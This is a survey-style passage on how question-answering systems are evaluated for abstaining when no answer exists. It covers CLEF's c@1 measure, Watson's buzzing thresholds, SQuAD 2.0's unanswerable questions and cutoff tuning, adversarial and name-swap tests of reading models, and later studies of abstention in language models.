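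| Group and language | Withheld answers wrong | Given answers wrong | Score without blanks | c@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koblenz-Landau, German | 130 of 158 (82%) | 55% | 0.404 | 0.441 |
| Iași, English | 71 of 100 (71%) | 51% | 0.522 | 0.538 |
| UNED, English | 25 of 55 (45%) | 40% | 0.606 | 0.608 |
| UNED, Spanish | 33 of 58 (57%) | 59% | 0.416 | 0.413 |

Koblenz-Landau's system could clearly distinguish its weak answers from its strong ones, but the system from UNED, the Spanish university where Peñas and Rodrigo worked, hardly could. In English, the answers UNED's system withheld were only a little worse than the ones it gave, and in Spanish they were no worse. It still had the highest score in English because it was good at finding the right paragraph and left few questions unanswered.

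UNED had more trouble the next year. Peñas, Forner and colleagues (2010), in *Overview of ResPubliQA 2010*, describe that round's two tasks, one requiring a paragraph and the other an exact answer. Rodrigo, Pérez-Iglesias and colleagues (2010), in *A Question Answering System based on Information Retrieval and Validation*, report that UNED's validator rejected too many correct answers and lowered the system's overall performance, which they attribute to overly strict rules.

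The Romanian Academy's group used blanks most successfully. Its better run answered 344 of the 500 questions in Romanian and got 260 right, or 76%. It scored a c@1 of 0.68, the highest of the campaign, while UNED's best English run scored 0.61 despite having 28 more right answers. The group submitted none of its withheld answers, so it is unknown how many of the 156 blanks were good decisions. Comparing scores across languages is risky, even with the same questions, because some languages may be harder for the systems to process.

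In each language, the run that led on c@1 would also have led if every system had returned its withheld answers. The overview describes one real change in the English rankings, where Iași's better run overtook a baseline that returned the paragraph its search engine ranked first. Iași's run had 20 fewer right answers than the baseline but 32 fewer wrong ones.

The choice of measure mattered more than the option to leave questions unanswered. A run from the Search and Information Extraction Lab in India answered only 91 of the 500 English questions, getting 54 right and 37 wrong. It ranked 12th of the 14 English runs by c@1, baselines included. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones would have put it sixth, ahead of a run with 240 right answers and 260 wrong ones. Which ranking is better depends on how the answers are used. A lawyer who would act on whatever paragraph came back might well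 prefer the cautious system, while one who would read the paragraph carefully first would want the system that answered every question.

### When a wrong answer costs money

On the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the host reads out a clue, and the first of three contestants to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer earns the clue's dollar value, while a wrong one loses the same amount and gives the others a chance to answer. If only the dollar amounts matter, the error penalty is L = 1, so a contestant should buzz when more than 50% sure.

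Rivals complicate the calculation because staying silent may let them win the money. Suppose a contestant cares only about the lead over one rival, who would gain 0.8 of the clue's value on average if given the chance. Silence then reduces the lead by an average of 0.8 times the clue's value. Buzzing increases it by the clue's full value with probability p and otherwise reduces it by an average of 1.8 times that value, because the contestant loses 1 and the rival gains 0.8. Buzzing is therefore better when p is above 1/2.8, or about 0.36. The right threshold also depends on the scores and the number of clues left.

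IBM built its Watson system to play this game. Peñas and Rodrigo cite it as an example of the idea behind answer validation, because it judged candidate answers before committing to one. *Building Watson* (2010), by Ferrucci and colleagues, describes the method. Watson generated many candidate answers to a clue and gathered evidence for each. Dozens of programs then scored the evidence, checking for example whether the candidate was the right type of thing or fitted the dates in the clue. A statistical model, trained on old clues with known answers, learned how much weight to give each score and combined the scores into an estimate of the chance that the candidate was right. Watson used this estimate and the state of the game to decide whether to buzz.

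The IBM team measured performance with a curve rather than a single number. They sorted a system's answers by confidence and plotted its precision, the share of attempted questions it got right, against the share it attempted. If a system gets 40% of all questions right and is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, its precision is 100% when it attempts 40% of the questions and 80% when it attempts half. A system with the same accuracy but worthless confidence scores has a precision of about 40% however few questions it attempts. Accuracy can't distinguish these two systems, and c@1 measures each only at the cutoff its builders chose.

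The team took its target from the same plot. Ferrucci and colleagues found that winning contestants typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and were right on 85% to 95% of those. Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row, answered 62% of the clues on average and was right on 92% of those. These figures understate how many clues contestants were willing to try, since a rival often buzzed first. By the end of 2008, Watson was right about 70% of the time when it attempted the 70% of clues it was most confident about, but it needed around two hours per clue on a single processor. IBM spread the work over thousands of processors, which cut the time to a few seconds. In February 2011, Watson beat Jennings and another champion, Brad Rutter, on television.

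## How did SQuAD 2.0 teach reading systems to say "no answer"?

TREC and CLEF tested complete systems, which had to search a large collection before answering. Researchers later built much larger tests of machine reading alone, where the program receives both the question and the passage. One of the most widely used is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowdworkers, people paid online for short tasks, wrote 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted the answers in the text.

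### A guaranteed answer

Each answer in SQuAD is a span, an unbroken stretch of the passage. This nearly guaranteed that every question could be answered from its passage, but when other workers answered the development and test questions again, 2.6% of the questions were marked unanswerable by at least one of them.

SQuAD's two scores are exact match, which gives a point only for returning the right span, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the answer is "John Elway" and a system returns "Elway", everything it returned is correct (a precision of 1), but it covers only half of the answer (a recall of 0.5). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.67 here.

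Most neural systems of the time gave every word in the passage one score as a possible start of the answer and another as a possible end. They converted these scores into probabilities that added up to 1 and returned the most likely span, so they always gave an answer, even if the passage didn't contain one. If three candidate spans score 8, 3 and 1, for example, the first gets 99% of the probability. Scores of 2, −3 and −5 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. The lower scores might be a sign that none of the spans fits the question, but the conversion discards that information.

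By 2017 the best systems were close to the human score on SQuAD. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested whether these systems could tell a sentence that answers a question from one that only shares words with it. In one example, a leading system was given a passage in which John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, it correctly answered Elway. When Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

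A program wrote most of these sentences. It replaced names, numbers and adjectives in the question with similar or opposite ones, picked a fake answer of the right type, and combined the altered question and fake answer into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. Jia and Liang tried up to five such sentences on each system and kept the one that lowered its score most. The average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With one sentence chosen at random, the systems' average fell to about 47, while human F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2. In four systems that were examined more closely, 96.6% of the new errors were spans from the added sentence.

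Training on such sentences raised one system's score on the altered passages from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang put the extra sentence at the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

### Unanswerable questions that were too easy

The questions in this experiment still had answers. Asking a question that the passage doesn't answer tests more directly whether a system checks its answer, and two earlier datasets had included such questions.

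In *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) showed crowdworkers only the headline and summary points of a CNN article and asked them to write questions about the rest. Writing questions without seeing the full text is closer to how people ask questions when they want to know something. Other workers then looked for answers in the full text and agreed that 9.5% of the questions had none. But Trischler and colleagues left these questions out of their experiments, and Rajpurkar and colleagues later found that some of them did have answers.

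In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) created more than two million unanswerable examples by pairing questions with sentences that didn't answer them. For instance, they paired "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" with a sentence about her job as chancellor. These examples were easy to produce, but a system could often spot the mismatch because the sentence contained nothing of the right type, such as another person's name. In a sample of 40 examples, only 14 contained a wrong answer of the right type. Levy and colleagues' system wrongly answered two of those 14 and one of the other 26.

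### Writing impossible questions

For SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted unanswerable questions that systems could not detect with simple shortcuts. Each question had to be about the paragraph's topic, so that counting shared words would not reveal that it was unanswerable. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, if a question asked which company was founded in 1992, the paragraph had to mention a company.

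Crowdworkers saw a whole article and wrote up to five impossible questions for each paragraph, highlighting a plausible answer to each question. The instructions suggested altering an existing question. For example, "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" was changed to ask about decentralization according to the local government, which the passage mentioned but didn't quote. Workers earned $10.50 an hour and were advised to spend seven minutes on each paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues dropped the work of anyone who had written 25 or fewer questions on an article, since people who misunderstood the task tended to give up early.

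They then read 100 of the resulting questions from the development set, the part of a dataset researchers use to adjust their systems before the final test.

| Kind of question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped name, number or date | 21% | The passage gives a forecast from the third report on sea levels. The question asks for the fourth report's. |
| Opposite word | 20% | An extinction let rainforests spread. The question asks which extinction made them decline. |
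| Mutually exclusive condition | 15% | A company waived a charge for some subscribers. The question asks what it gave away unconditionally. |
| Negation | 9% | Pharmacies outsource some work. The question asks what they have never outsourced. |
| Impossible condition | 4% | An army left a city and later returned. The question asks after which battle it left for good. |
| Other missing information | 24% | Scientists identified the bacterium behind the Black Death. The question asks who discovered it. |
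| Answerable after all | 7% | |

Some of these questions assume something that the passage contradicts. A helpful person would correct the assumption by pointing out that the company gave nothing away unconditionally, but SQuAD 2.0 counts only an empty response as correct.

Rajpurkar and colleagues combined the new questions with the old answerable ones, keeping the same division of articles.

| Part | Questions | Unanswerable | Share |
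|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 130,319 | 43,498 | 33.4% |
| Development | 11,873 | 5,945 | 50.1% |
| Test | 8,862 | 4,332 | 48.9% |

The share of unanswerable questions is lower in the training set because 157 of its 442 articles have none. Rajpurkar and colleagues removed such articles from the development and test sets.

### Half marks for an empty page

SQuAD 2.0 gives full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable question, so a program that abstains on every question without reading it scores 50.07% on the development set and 48.9% on the test set.

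That is more than a good system of the older kind was likely to score. DocQA + ELMo, the strongest system Rajpurkar and colleagues tried, had an F1 of 85.8 on version 1.1. If it had done equally well on the answerable questions in the new test and never declined to answer, it would have scored about 44. Builders therefore had to work on abstention to do well on SQuAD 2.0, even though a wrong answer scored no lower than a missed one.

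After training on SQuAD 2.0, DocQA + ELMo reached an F1 of 66.3 on the test set. Crowdworkers scored 89.5, a lead of 23.2 points, compared with 5.4 on version 1.1. The human scores for the two versions are not quite comparable, because Stanford measured one person's answers for version 1.1 but took a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question for version 2.0. A system that declined every question without reading would have scored 48.9. DocQA + ELMo beat that baseline by about 17 points, and the crowdworkers beat it by about 41.

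Rajpurkar and colleagues tested whether hand-written unanswerable questions were worth the expense by training and testing the same systems on two cheaper kinds. One kind paired a question with a different paragraph from the same article that shared some of the question's words. The other used rules to swap names and numbers in existing questions or replace words with their opposites, much as Jia and Liang had done. In each case, about half of the evaluation questions were unanswerable.

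| Source of the unanswerable questions | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Edited by rules | 89.6 |
| Paired with another paragraph | 83.0 |
| Written by crowdworkers | 67.6 |

A system that trains on rule-edited questions can learn to spot the edits, as Jia and Liang's retrained system had done, even though the questions look difficult. People make a wider variety of changes. The plausible answers also helped make the questions difficult. When DocQA + ELMo answered an unanswerable question, its response exactly matched the crowdworker's plausible answer 55% of the time. When people made the same mistake, their response matched it 46% of the time.

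### A score for "no answer"

To decline to answer, a system needs an alternative to compare with its best span. Levy and colleagues had provided one in 2017 by adding a no-answer option, with a score learned in training, to the list of possible starts and ends. In the earlier example, where the spans score 8, 3 and 1, a no-answer option that always scores 4 would get about 2% of the probability. If the spans scored 2, −3 and −5 instead, it would get 88%. The added option lets the system respond to how high the span scores are, as well as to the differences between them.

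*BERT*, a language model from Google, used a more flexible version of this idea. As *BERT* (2018) explains, the model reads the question and passage together, with a special marker in front. In training, the marker's position serves as the correct start and end for every unanswerable question. The no-answer score therefore depends on the particular question and passage, and 43,498 training examples push it up when the answer is missing. To respond to a new question, the system takes these steps:

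1. It adds the start and end scores of every possible span and keeps the span with the highest total.
2. It adds the marker's own start and end scores to get the no-answer score.
3. It subtracts the no-answer score from the best span's score to get a margin.
4. It returns the span if the margin is above a cutoff, and otherwise returns nothing.

Some invented scores illustrate this for the question about the name of the 1937 treaty. The plausible wrong answer in the passage is "Bald Eagle Protection Act". "Bald" scores 4.1 as a start and "Act" scores 3.5 as an end, which totals 7.6. The no-answer marker scores 3.2 as a start and 3.0 as an end, which totals 6.2. The margin is 1.4, so with a cutoff of 0 the system gives the wrong answer.

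Developers choose the cutoff by trying every useful value on the development set and keeping the one with the highest F1. The table shows this for six questions, ordered by margin, with the treaty question third. Declining all six earns 3 points, and each row gives the total after lowering the cutoff just enough to answer that question too.

| Question | Margin | Has an answer? | Points if answered | Points if declined | Total so far |
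|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.1 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 (treaty) | 1.4 | No | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | No | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 6 | −2.0 | No | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

The best cutoff lies between 1.4 and 3.1. With a cutoff of 2, the system scores 5 points out of 6, compared with 3.5 for a cutoff of 0. It now declines the treaty question but also withholds a half-right answer to question 4.

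This cutoff suits a test where half the questions are unanswerable. If each answerable question counted three times, only a quarter of the test would be unanswerable. A cutoff of 2 would then score 9 points out of 12, while a cutoff of 0.5 would score 9.5. The developer would choose 0.5, and the system would again call the treaty the Bald Eagle Protection Act, even though the way it reads had not changed.

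In *U-Net*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2018) found that their system's default cutoff of 0.5 for answering a question suited the training data but not the test data, which had a larger share of unanswerable questions. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 made the system decline to answer more often and slightly improved its overall score.

Tuning can also hide a failure. *Exploring Neural Net Augmentation to BERT for Question Answering on SQUAD 2.0* (2019) gives development scores for several systems before and after adjusting the cutoff. One rose from an F1 of 47.9 to 70.1. Another rose from 7.5 to 50.07, which is exactly the score for declining every question, so the adjusted cutoff almost certainly made that system do so.

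A model like BERT can process only a limited amount of text at once, so developers cut long passages into overlapping windows and score each separately. *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* (2020) describes the usual rule, which compares the best span from any window with the lowest no-answer score from any window. Averaging the no-answer scores would be misleading, because most windows of a long passage lack the answer even when the passage contains it.

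### Checking the candidate

Some groups doubted that one comparison could both choose an answer and decide whether the question had one. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Read + Verify*, pointed out that when the spans and the no-answer option share a fixed total of probability, too much confidence in a wrong span lowers the probability of no answer. They trained their system on each task separately as well as jointly, using the crowdworkers' plausible answers to teach it to find a candidate even for unanswerable questions. A second program then compared the question with the sentence containing the candidate, much like the validators at CLEF. The system averaged the two programs' no-answer probabilities to decide whether to answer. Adding the second program raised F1 on the development set from 73.7 to 74.8.

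Sun and colleagues combined reading and checking in a single model. Removing the checking part lowered its score by 5.5 points. They also found that training the model to locate answers made it much better at recognising when there was none. Trained on both tasks, it correctly classified 80.2% of the development questions as answerable or unanswerable, compared with 67.1% when trained on classification alone. Learning to classify questions did not make the model better at locating answers.

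### Past the human score

Stanford kept the test questions secret. Research groups submitted their systems, and Stanford ran them and published the scores on a leaderboard. These entries mark the main steps:

| Date | System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2018 | DocQA + ELMo, the best of the first baselines | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| 15 August 2018 | Hu and colleagues' system | 71.8 | 74.3 |
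| 13 September 2018 | nlnet, Microsoft | 74.3 | 77.1 |
| 8 November 2018 | BERT, Google | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| 20 March 2019 | BERT + DAE + AoA, HIT and iFLYTEK | 87.1 | 89.5 |
| 20 July 2019 | RoBERTa, Facebook | 86.8 | 89.8 |
| 18 September 2019 | ALBERT, Google and TTIC | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| 4 June 2021 | IE-Net, Ricoh | 90.9 | 93.2 |
| | Crowdworkers | 86.8 | 89.5 |

The first system to beat the crowdworkers on both exact match and F1 was an ensemble (a combination of several models' outputs), on 20 March 2019, less than ten months after the first baselines. Its F1 was 89.474 against their 89.452, a lead of about two questions out of 8,862. RoBERTa was the first single model with a higher F1 than the crowdworkers, but its exact match score was lower than theirs by about one question. Six days later, another single model, from an anonymous group, beat the crowdworkers on both scores.

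Better language models account for most of this progress. BERT used only the plain no-answer score and a tuned cutoff, yet it scored about five points higher than the best earlier system. It was trained on a large amount of ordinary text before it was trained on SQuAD questions. Replacing BERT with ALBERT, a later model of the same family, raised the single-model score from 83.1 to 90.9.

Extra checking still helped, but by much less. *Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zhang, Yang and Zhao, 2020) described a system that first skims the passage to judge whether the question has an answer, then reads closely and verifies its candidate answer. Its leaderboard entry built on ALBERT scored 91.4, half a point more than ALBERT alone. With another model, ELECTRA, the gain was 0.7 points.

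The crowdworkers' score is a modest standard for reading. They had about a minute per question and no large set of labeled examples to learn from, while the systems had 130,319 examples of what the question writers counted as answerable. Outscoring the crowdworkers therefore showed skill at this kind of question, but not necessarily at recognizing other kinds of missing answers.

By 2021 the test could measure little further progress. If 7% of its supposedly unanswerable questions do have answers, as in the development sample, a system that read every passage perfectly would still lose about 3.4 points, half the 6.8 points that separated IE-Net from a perfect score. This estimate is rough because the sample had only 100 questions. IE-Net was still in first place in May 2024, and the most recent entries, from September 2023, scored below the crowdworkers.

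## Did systems trained on SQuAD 2.0 recognise missing answers elsewhere?

A system can score well on SQuAD 2.0 by checking whether the passage supports its answer, or by learning what crowdworkers tend to write when asked for an impossible question. Scores on Stanford's leaderboard don't show which method a system uses, because crowdworkers wrote the training and test questions under the same instructions. Several groups therefore tried SQuAD 2.0 systems on altered questions and on questions from other sources.

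### Clues in the wording

Rajpurkar and colleagues had suggested altering an existing question until it had no answer. Quick ways to do this include inserting "never", using an opposite or swapping a name. The workers who wrote the answerable questions asked about things the text stated, so they had little reason to use negatives, and negative words appeared mostly in the unanswerable questions.

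Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found that 85% of the questions containing "n't" in the SQuAD 2.0 training set are impossible, as are 89% of those containing "never", compared with a third of all questions. "N't" is therefore about 11 times as common in impossible questions as in answerable ones, so a system could learn to decline to answer whenever it appears.

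Sen and Saffari trained a BERT model on each of five datasets, then negated the test questions, for example by changing "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader". The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 gave its original answer less than 3% of the time, while the other four did so between 48% and 94% of the time. Sen and Saffari attribute the difference to the imbalance in the training data. Their results can't confirm this, because they didn't check whether the model would also decline a negated question that has an answer, such as which of two companies did not pay a dividend.

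But negation can explain only a small part of the high scores. It accounted for 9% of the impossible questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues examined, or less than 5% of the whole test. A swapped name is harder to detect from the wording, because a question about "the fourth assessment report" looks normal until someone compares it with the passage. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) reports that a model given only the question correctly classified 63% of SQuAD 2.0 questions as answerable or not, compared with about 50% for guessing. The same approach exceeded 70% on Natural Questions and TyDi QA, two datasets of questions from people looking for information.

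Zhang and colleagues tried even simpler classifiers, based on word frequencies or on the lengths of the question and passage. On SQuAD 2.0, these classifiers scored 51% to 54%, averaged across answerable and unanswerable questions. On RepLiQA, a 2024 dataset about invented documents, counting the words in the question and passage was enough to score 95%. By comparison, SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers left few such clues to which questions were unanswerable.

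Sen and Saffari also tested their SQuAD 2.0 model with the question removed entirely. Its F1 was 49.5, about 65% of its normal score. A model that declines every question would score 50.07 on this test, so theirs probably declined almost every blank question, which is the right response.

A system can also take shortcuts when it does use the passage. Sen and Saffari found that the more words an impossible question shared with its passage, the fewer of their five models recognised it as impossible. The models seemed to treat a close match in wording as a sign that the passage contained the answer.

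### Other kinds of missing answers

In *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, Yatskar (2018) examined the questions on 50 passages from each dataset. QuAC and CoQA consist of conversations in which one crowdworker asks questions about a text and another answers. In QuAC, the person asking can't see the text. The table shows why questions marked unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC had no answer.

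| Reason | SQuAD 2.0 (230 questions) | QuAC (73 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical combination of names, or invented names | 21.3% | 5.5% |
| Assumes something the passage contradicts | 21.3% | 0% |
| About something the passage only touches on | 13.5% | 16.4% |
| Asks for a plausible detail that the passage omits | 16.1% | 71.2% |
| Asks for the opposite of what the passage states | 16.1% | 0% |
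| Answerable after all | 10.9% | 6.8% |

Most of QuAC's unanswerable questions ask for a detail that the text could have included but didn't. Only a sixth of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are of this kind. CoQA had five questions marked unanswerable, two of them by mistake.

Yatskar then trained the same type of model on each dataset and tested it on the others. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 had an F1 of 34.3 on QuAC, compared with 60.6 for one trained on QuAC. On CoQA, the scores were 41.4 and 67.6. In the other direction, models trained on QuAC and CoQA scored 25.4 and 38.1 on SQuAD 2.0, lower than if they had declined every question.

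These scores are weak evidence about abstention in particular, because about a fifth of the questions in QuAC and CoQA need a yes or no answer, which models don't learn to give from SQuAD 2.0, and questions often refer back to earlier ones. Training on SQuAD 2.0 before the target dataset still helped, raising scores by 2.0 points on QuAC and 1.6 on CoQA.

### Keeping the answer when the question changes

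About a fifth of the crowdworkers' impossible questions relied on a swapped name, number or date, so a system trained on SQuAD 2.0 saw many such swaps. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (2020), Welbl, Minervini and colleagues tested whether a BERT model had learned to detect them. Asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", the model gave the correct answer, San Mateo, a probability of 98%. When Welbl and colleagues replaced Fort Caroline with Robert Oppenheimer, the model still answered San Mateo, with a probability of 99%.

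A program searched for such failures automatically. In each question the model had answered, it replaced names with others that an automatic tagger had put in the same category, choosing from about 5,000 per category. A replacement counted as a success only if the model gave the same answer with a higher probability than before. By trying 32 names and making one replacement, the program fooled the model on 34% of the questions. With up to six replacements and 256 names tried at each step, it fooled the model on 54.7%.

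Some altered questions were nonsensical or still had the same answer. Welbl and colleagues read 100 successes from the larger search and judged 84% valid, meaning the question had become unanswerable or needed a different answer. That suggests the model genuinely failed on about 46% of the questions. This is a worst case, because the program could try thousands of versions of each question and needed only one to work. The model would do much better on a single altered question chosen at random.

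Training on unanswerable questions still helped. A model trained on the original SQuAD failed on 70% of the questions in the smaller search, about twice the rate of the SQuAD 2.0 model. The comparison slightly favours the SQuAD 2.0 model, because the older model had no way to leave a question unanswered.

Welbl and colleagues then added altered questions, labelled as having no answer, to the training data. In one version the program chose the alterations at random, and in the other it searched for ones that caused the model to make mistakes.

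| Training | Fooled in the larger search | F1 on answerable questions | F1 on impossible questions | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 only | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| With random alterations | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| With alterations that fooled the model | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Random alterations reduced the failures most, and the improvement held for names not in the training data. But the model also lost 4.9 points on answerable questions, so part of the improvement may have come from a greater tendency to decline. That can't be the whole explanation, because similar training also raised F1 from 66.0 to 70.3 on Jia and Liang's passages with distracting sentences, where every question has an answer. Alterations chosen to fool the model gave a better balance, roughly halving the failures while lowering the score on answerable questions by less than a point.

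*A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (2023) also reports significant gains on SQuAD 2.0 from automatically generated questions, but these don't show whether the models improved on other sources.

### Very simple questions from a new source

Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, built a test for missing answers outside SQuAD. They took sentences from a corpus in which annotators had marked events, times and places, and asked when or where an event happened. They checked every question by hand and edited some of the sentences to create three groups.

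- 238 questions had an answer in the sentence.
- 246 had no answer, and the sentence contained nothing of the right type. One asks "When was the arrest?" about the sentence "He was arrested for his crimes".
- 250 had no answer, but the sentence contained a distractor of the right type. One asks where a woman lost her seat, when the sentence says only that she went to Mexico after losing it.

A person would find almost all of these easy. A BERT model that scored 81.0 on SQuAD 2.0 declined to answer only 28.5% of the unanswerable questions without a distractor and 20.8% of those with one. It had learned to decline questions about SQuAD's paragraphs, but here it usually gave an answer even when the sentence mentioned no time or place.

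Sulem and colleagues then trained the model on another task first. MNLI is a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, labelled according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The last label resembles the case of a missing answer. To test whether this label mattered, they trained another model on the same pairs with only two labels, contradiction and everything else. The scores below are F1, which for unanswerable questions is the share of questions the model declined to answer.

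| Training | SQuAD 2.0 | New test, answerable | No answer, no distractor | No answer, with distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 only | 81.0 | 62.4 | 28.5 | 20.8 |
| MNLI with three labels, then SQuAD 2.0 | 81.9 | 71.7 | 75.6 | 46.4 |
| MNLI with two labels, then SQuAD 2.0 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 47.2 | 26.0 |

The three-label version declined far more of the unanswerable questions and also did better on the answerable ones, so it was not just declining more often. Part of the gain may come from MNLI's format, since MNLI and the new test both use single sentences, while SQuAD uses paragraphs. But the two-label version had the same sentences and gained much less, which suggests that learning the "leaves it open" label mattered. The two-label version also scored highest on SQuAD 2.0, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked a model that was worse than the three-label version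 at recognising missing answers elsewhere.

Some of these failures may come from a cutoff that suits SQuAD but not the new test. Sulem and colleagues report results at only one cutoff, so their figures can't show whether this happened.

Zhang and colleagues found a clear case of a misplaced cutoff in a separate experiment with short constructed scenarios. They trained detectors on the internal activity of two language models. Within each new scenario, the detectors almost always ranked a version containing the evidence above one containing an irrelevant sentence. With the cutoff from the training scenarios, however, the detectors scored only 64% and 59%, where guessing gets 50%. Setting the cutoff on other new scenarios raised the scores to 90% and 92%. These results show how poorly a cutoff can transfer to new scenarios. They don't show that the detectors understood the evidence, because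 a simple word-based classifier could also solve the task.

### Impossible or merely unfamiliar?

A system may also need to decline an answerable question that it would probably get wrong. In selective prediction, the system returns an answer only when its confidence in that answer is above a cutoff. Researchers plot accuracy against the share of questions answered, as IBM did for Watson, to see how many questions a system could answer at a required accuracy.

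Kamath and colleagues used BERT, trained on the original SQuAD, as the reading model. They tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, all answerable. The second program predicted the model's mistakes from seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained this program on examples from SQuAD and one of the four datasets not used in the test, and averaged the results over all 20 combinations.

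| How the system ranked its answers | Share answered at 80% accuracy | Share answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Second program, trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Second program, trained on SQuAD and another source | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row follows from the model's accuracy. It got about 59.9% of the mixed questions right, so even with every right answer ranked ahead of the wrong ones, it could answer only 59.9/0.8 = 74.9% of them before its accuracy fell below 80%. On 8,000 questions, using the second program instead of the model's own probability gives about 500 more right answers and 125 more wrong ones. Examples from another source helped even though the test questions came from a third source. But at 90% accuracy, the system answered less than half as many questions as a perfect ranking would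 have allowed.

The second program was poor at spotting SQuAD 2.0's impossible questions, partly because none of its seven input numbers directly measures whether the passage supports the answer. An unfamiliar question often comes with a passage of unusual length or a spread of probabilities that suggests the model may be wrong. But an impossible SQuAD question comes with an ordinary SQuAD passage and a tempting answer, so it looks like the questions the model usually gets right.

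Another difference is that declining to answer an unfamiliar question can lose a correct answer, while declining an impossible one never does. Kamath and colleagues' model got between 18% and 48% of the questions right on the unfamiliar datasets, so declining all of them would have thrown away many correct answers. Sulem and colleagues' unanswerable questions were hard for a SQuAD 2.0 system because they were both impossible and unfamiliar.

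### Matched pairs

A test can make surface cues less useful by pairing each unanswerable question with an almost identical answerable one and giving credit for a pair only when the system handles both questions correctly. A system that always declines or always answers scores 0, and one that declines half the questions at random gets at most a quarter of the pairs right.

SQuAD 2.0's altered questions come close to this design, but the test scores each question separately, and the altered wording can hint that a question has no answer. Editing the passage instead keeps the question the same in both halves of the pair. A system that looks only at the question must then give both halves the same response, so it can never get both right.

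Researchers have used edited passages to test reading more generally. For *CONDAQA* (2022), a dataset of 14,182 questions about negation, crowdworkers paraphrased a negative statement, changed what was negated or removed the negation, then answered the same questions about each version. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2021) tested 12 kinds of reading model with four training datasets and found that the models consistently struggled when an edit changed the meaning.

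One easy way to make a question unanswerable is to delete its whole passage, but this leaves an obvious gap. Zhang and colleagues trained some of their detectors on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions with the original passages and others on the same questions with no passage. They then tested both on new SQuAD articles with the passages in place. The detectors trained with passages were better at telling answerable from unanswerable questions, with an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.923 for one language model and 0.934 against 0.904 for the other. This advantage sometimes disappeared with a different training method.

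Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, removed much less. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives examples in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver must work out the rules and translate something new. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains *hoti*, the word for "is", so deleting that example leaves two questions without a word they need.

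For each example in a puzzle, a program counted the questions that needed a word found in no other example. It then deleted the example with the highest count. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, this left at least one question without a word it needed. Majmudar and Filatova also made a version of each puzzle with a random example deleted, for a total of 106 altered puzzles. They told three language models to use only the examples provided and to reply "N/A" when these were not enough.

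Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 30 of the altered puzzles, including nine that it had also abstained on in their original form. The other 21 were split almost evenly between random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11), so its abstentions had little to do with whether the missing example mattered. Gemini 3 Flash abstained on only two puzzles that it had attempted in their original form, and GPT-5.4 on none. But Gemini could often recognise the damage when asked to look for it. Given both versions of each puzzle and the answers, it judged 33 of the 46 damaged puzzles unsolvable.

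These results don't prove that the models were guessing. The program treats a word as lost if the whole word appears nowhere else, but a solver can sometimes rebuild it from parts that appear in other examples. The puzzles were also published between 2010 and 2025, so the models may have seen the answers in training. Finally, Majmudar and Filatova counted abstentions by puzzle. Most questions in a damaged puzzle could still be answered, so the counts don't show whether a model declined the right questions.

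Generated problems avoid some of these difficulties. Majmudar and Filatova compare their method with TreeCut, a 2025 test that builds arithmetic problems from a known chain of calculations and removes one link. The designer can then be certain that the answer is missing, and no model can have seen a published solution. However, the problems are artificial, unlike the linguistics puzzles, which people wrote for other people to solve.

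## What changes when questions come from people who do not know the answer?

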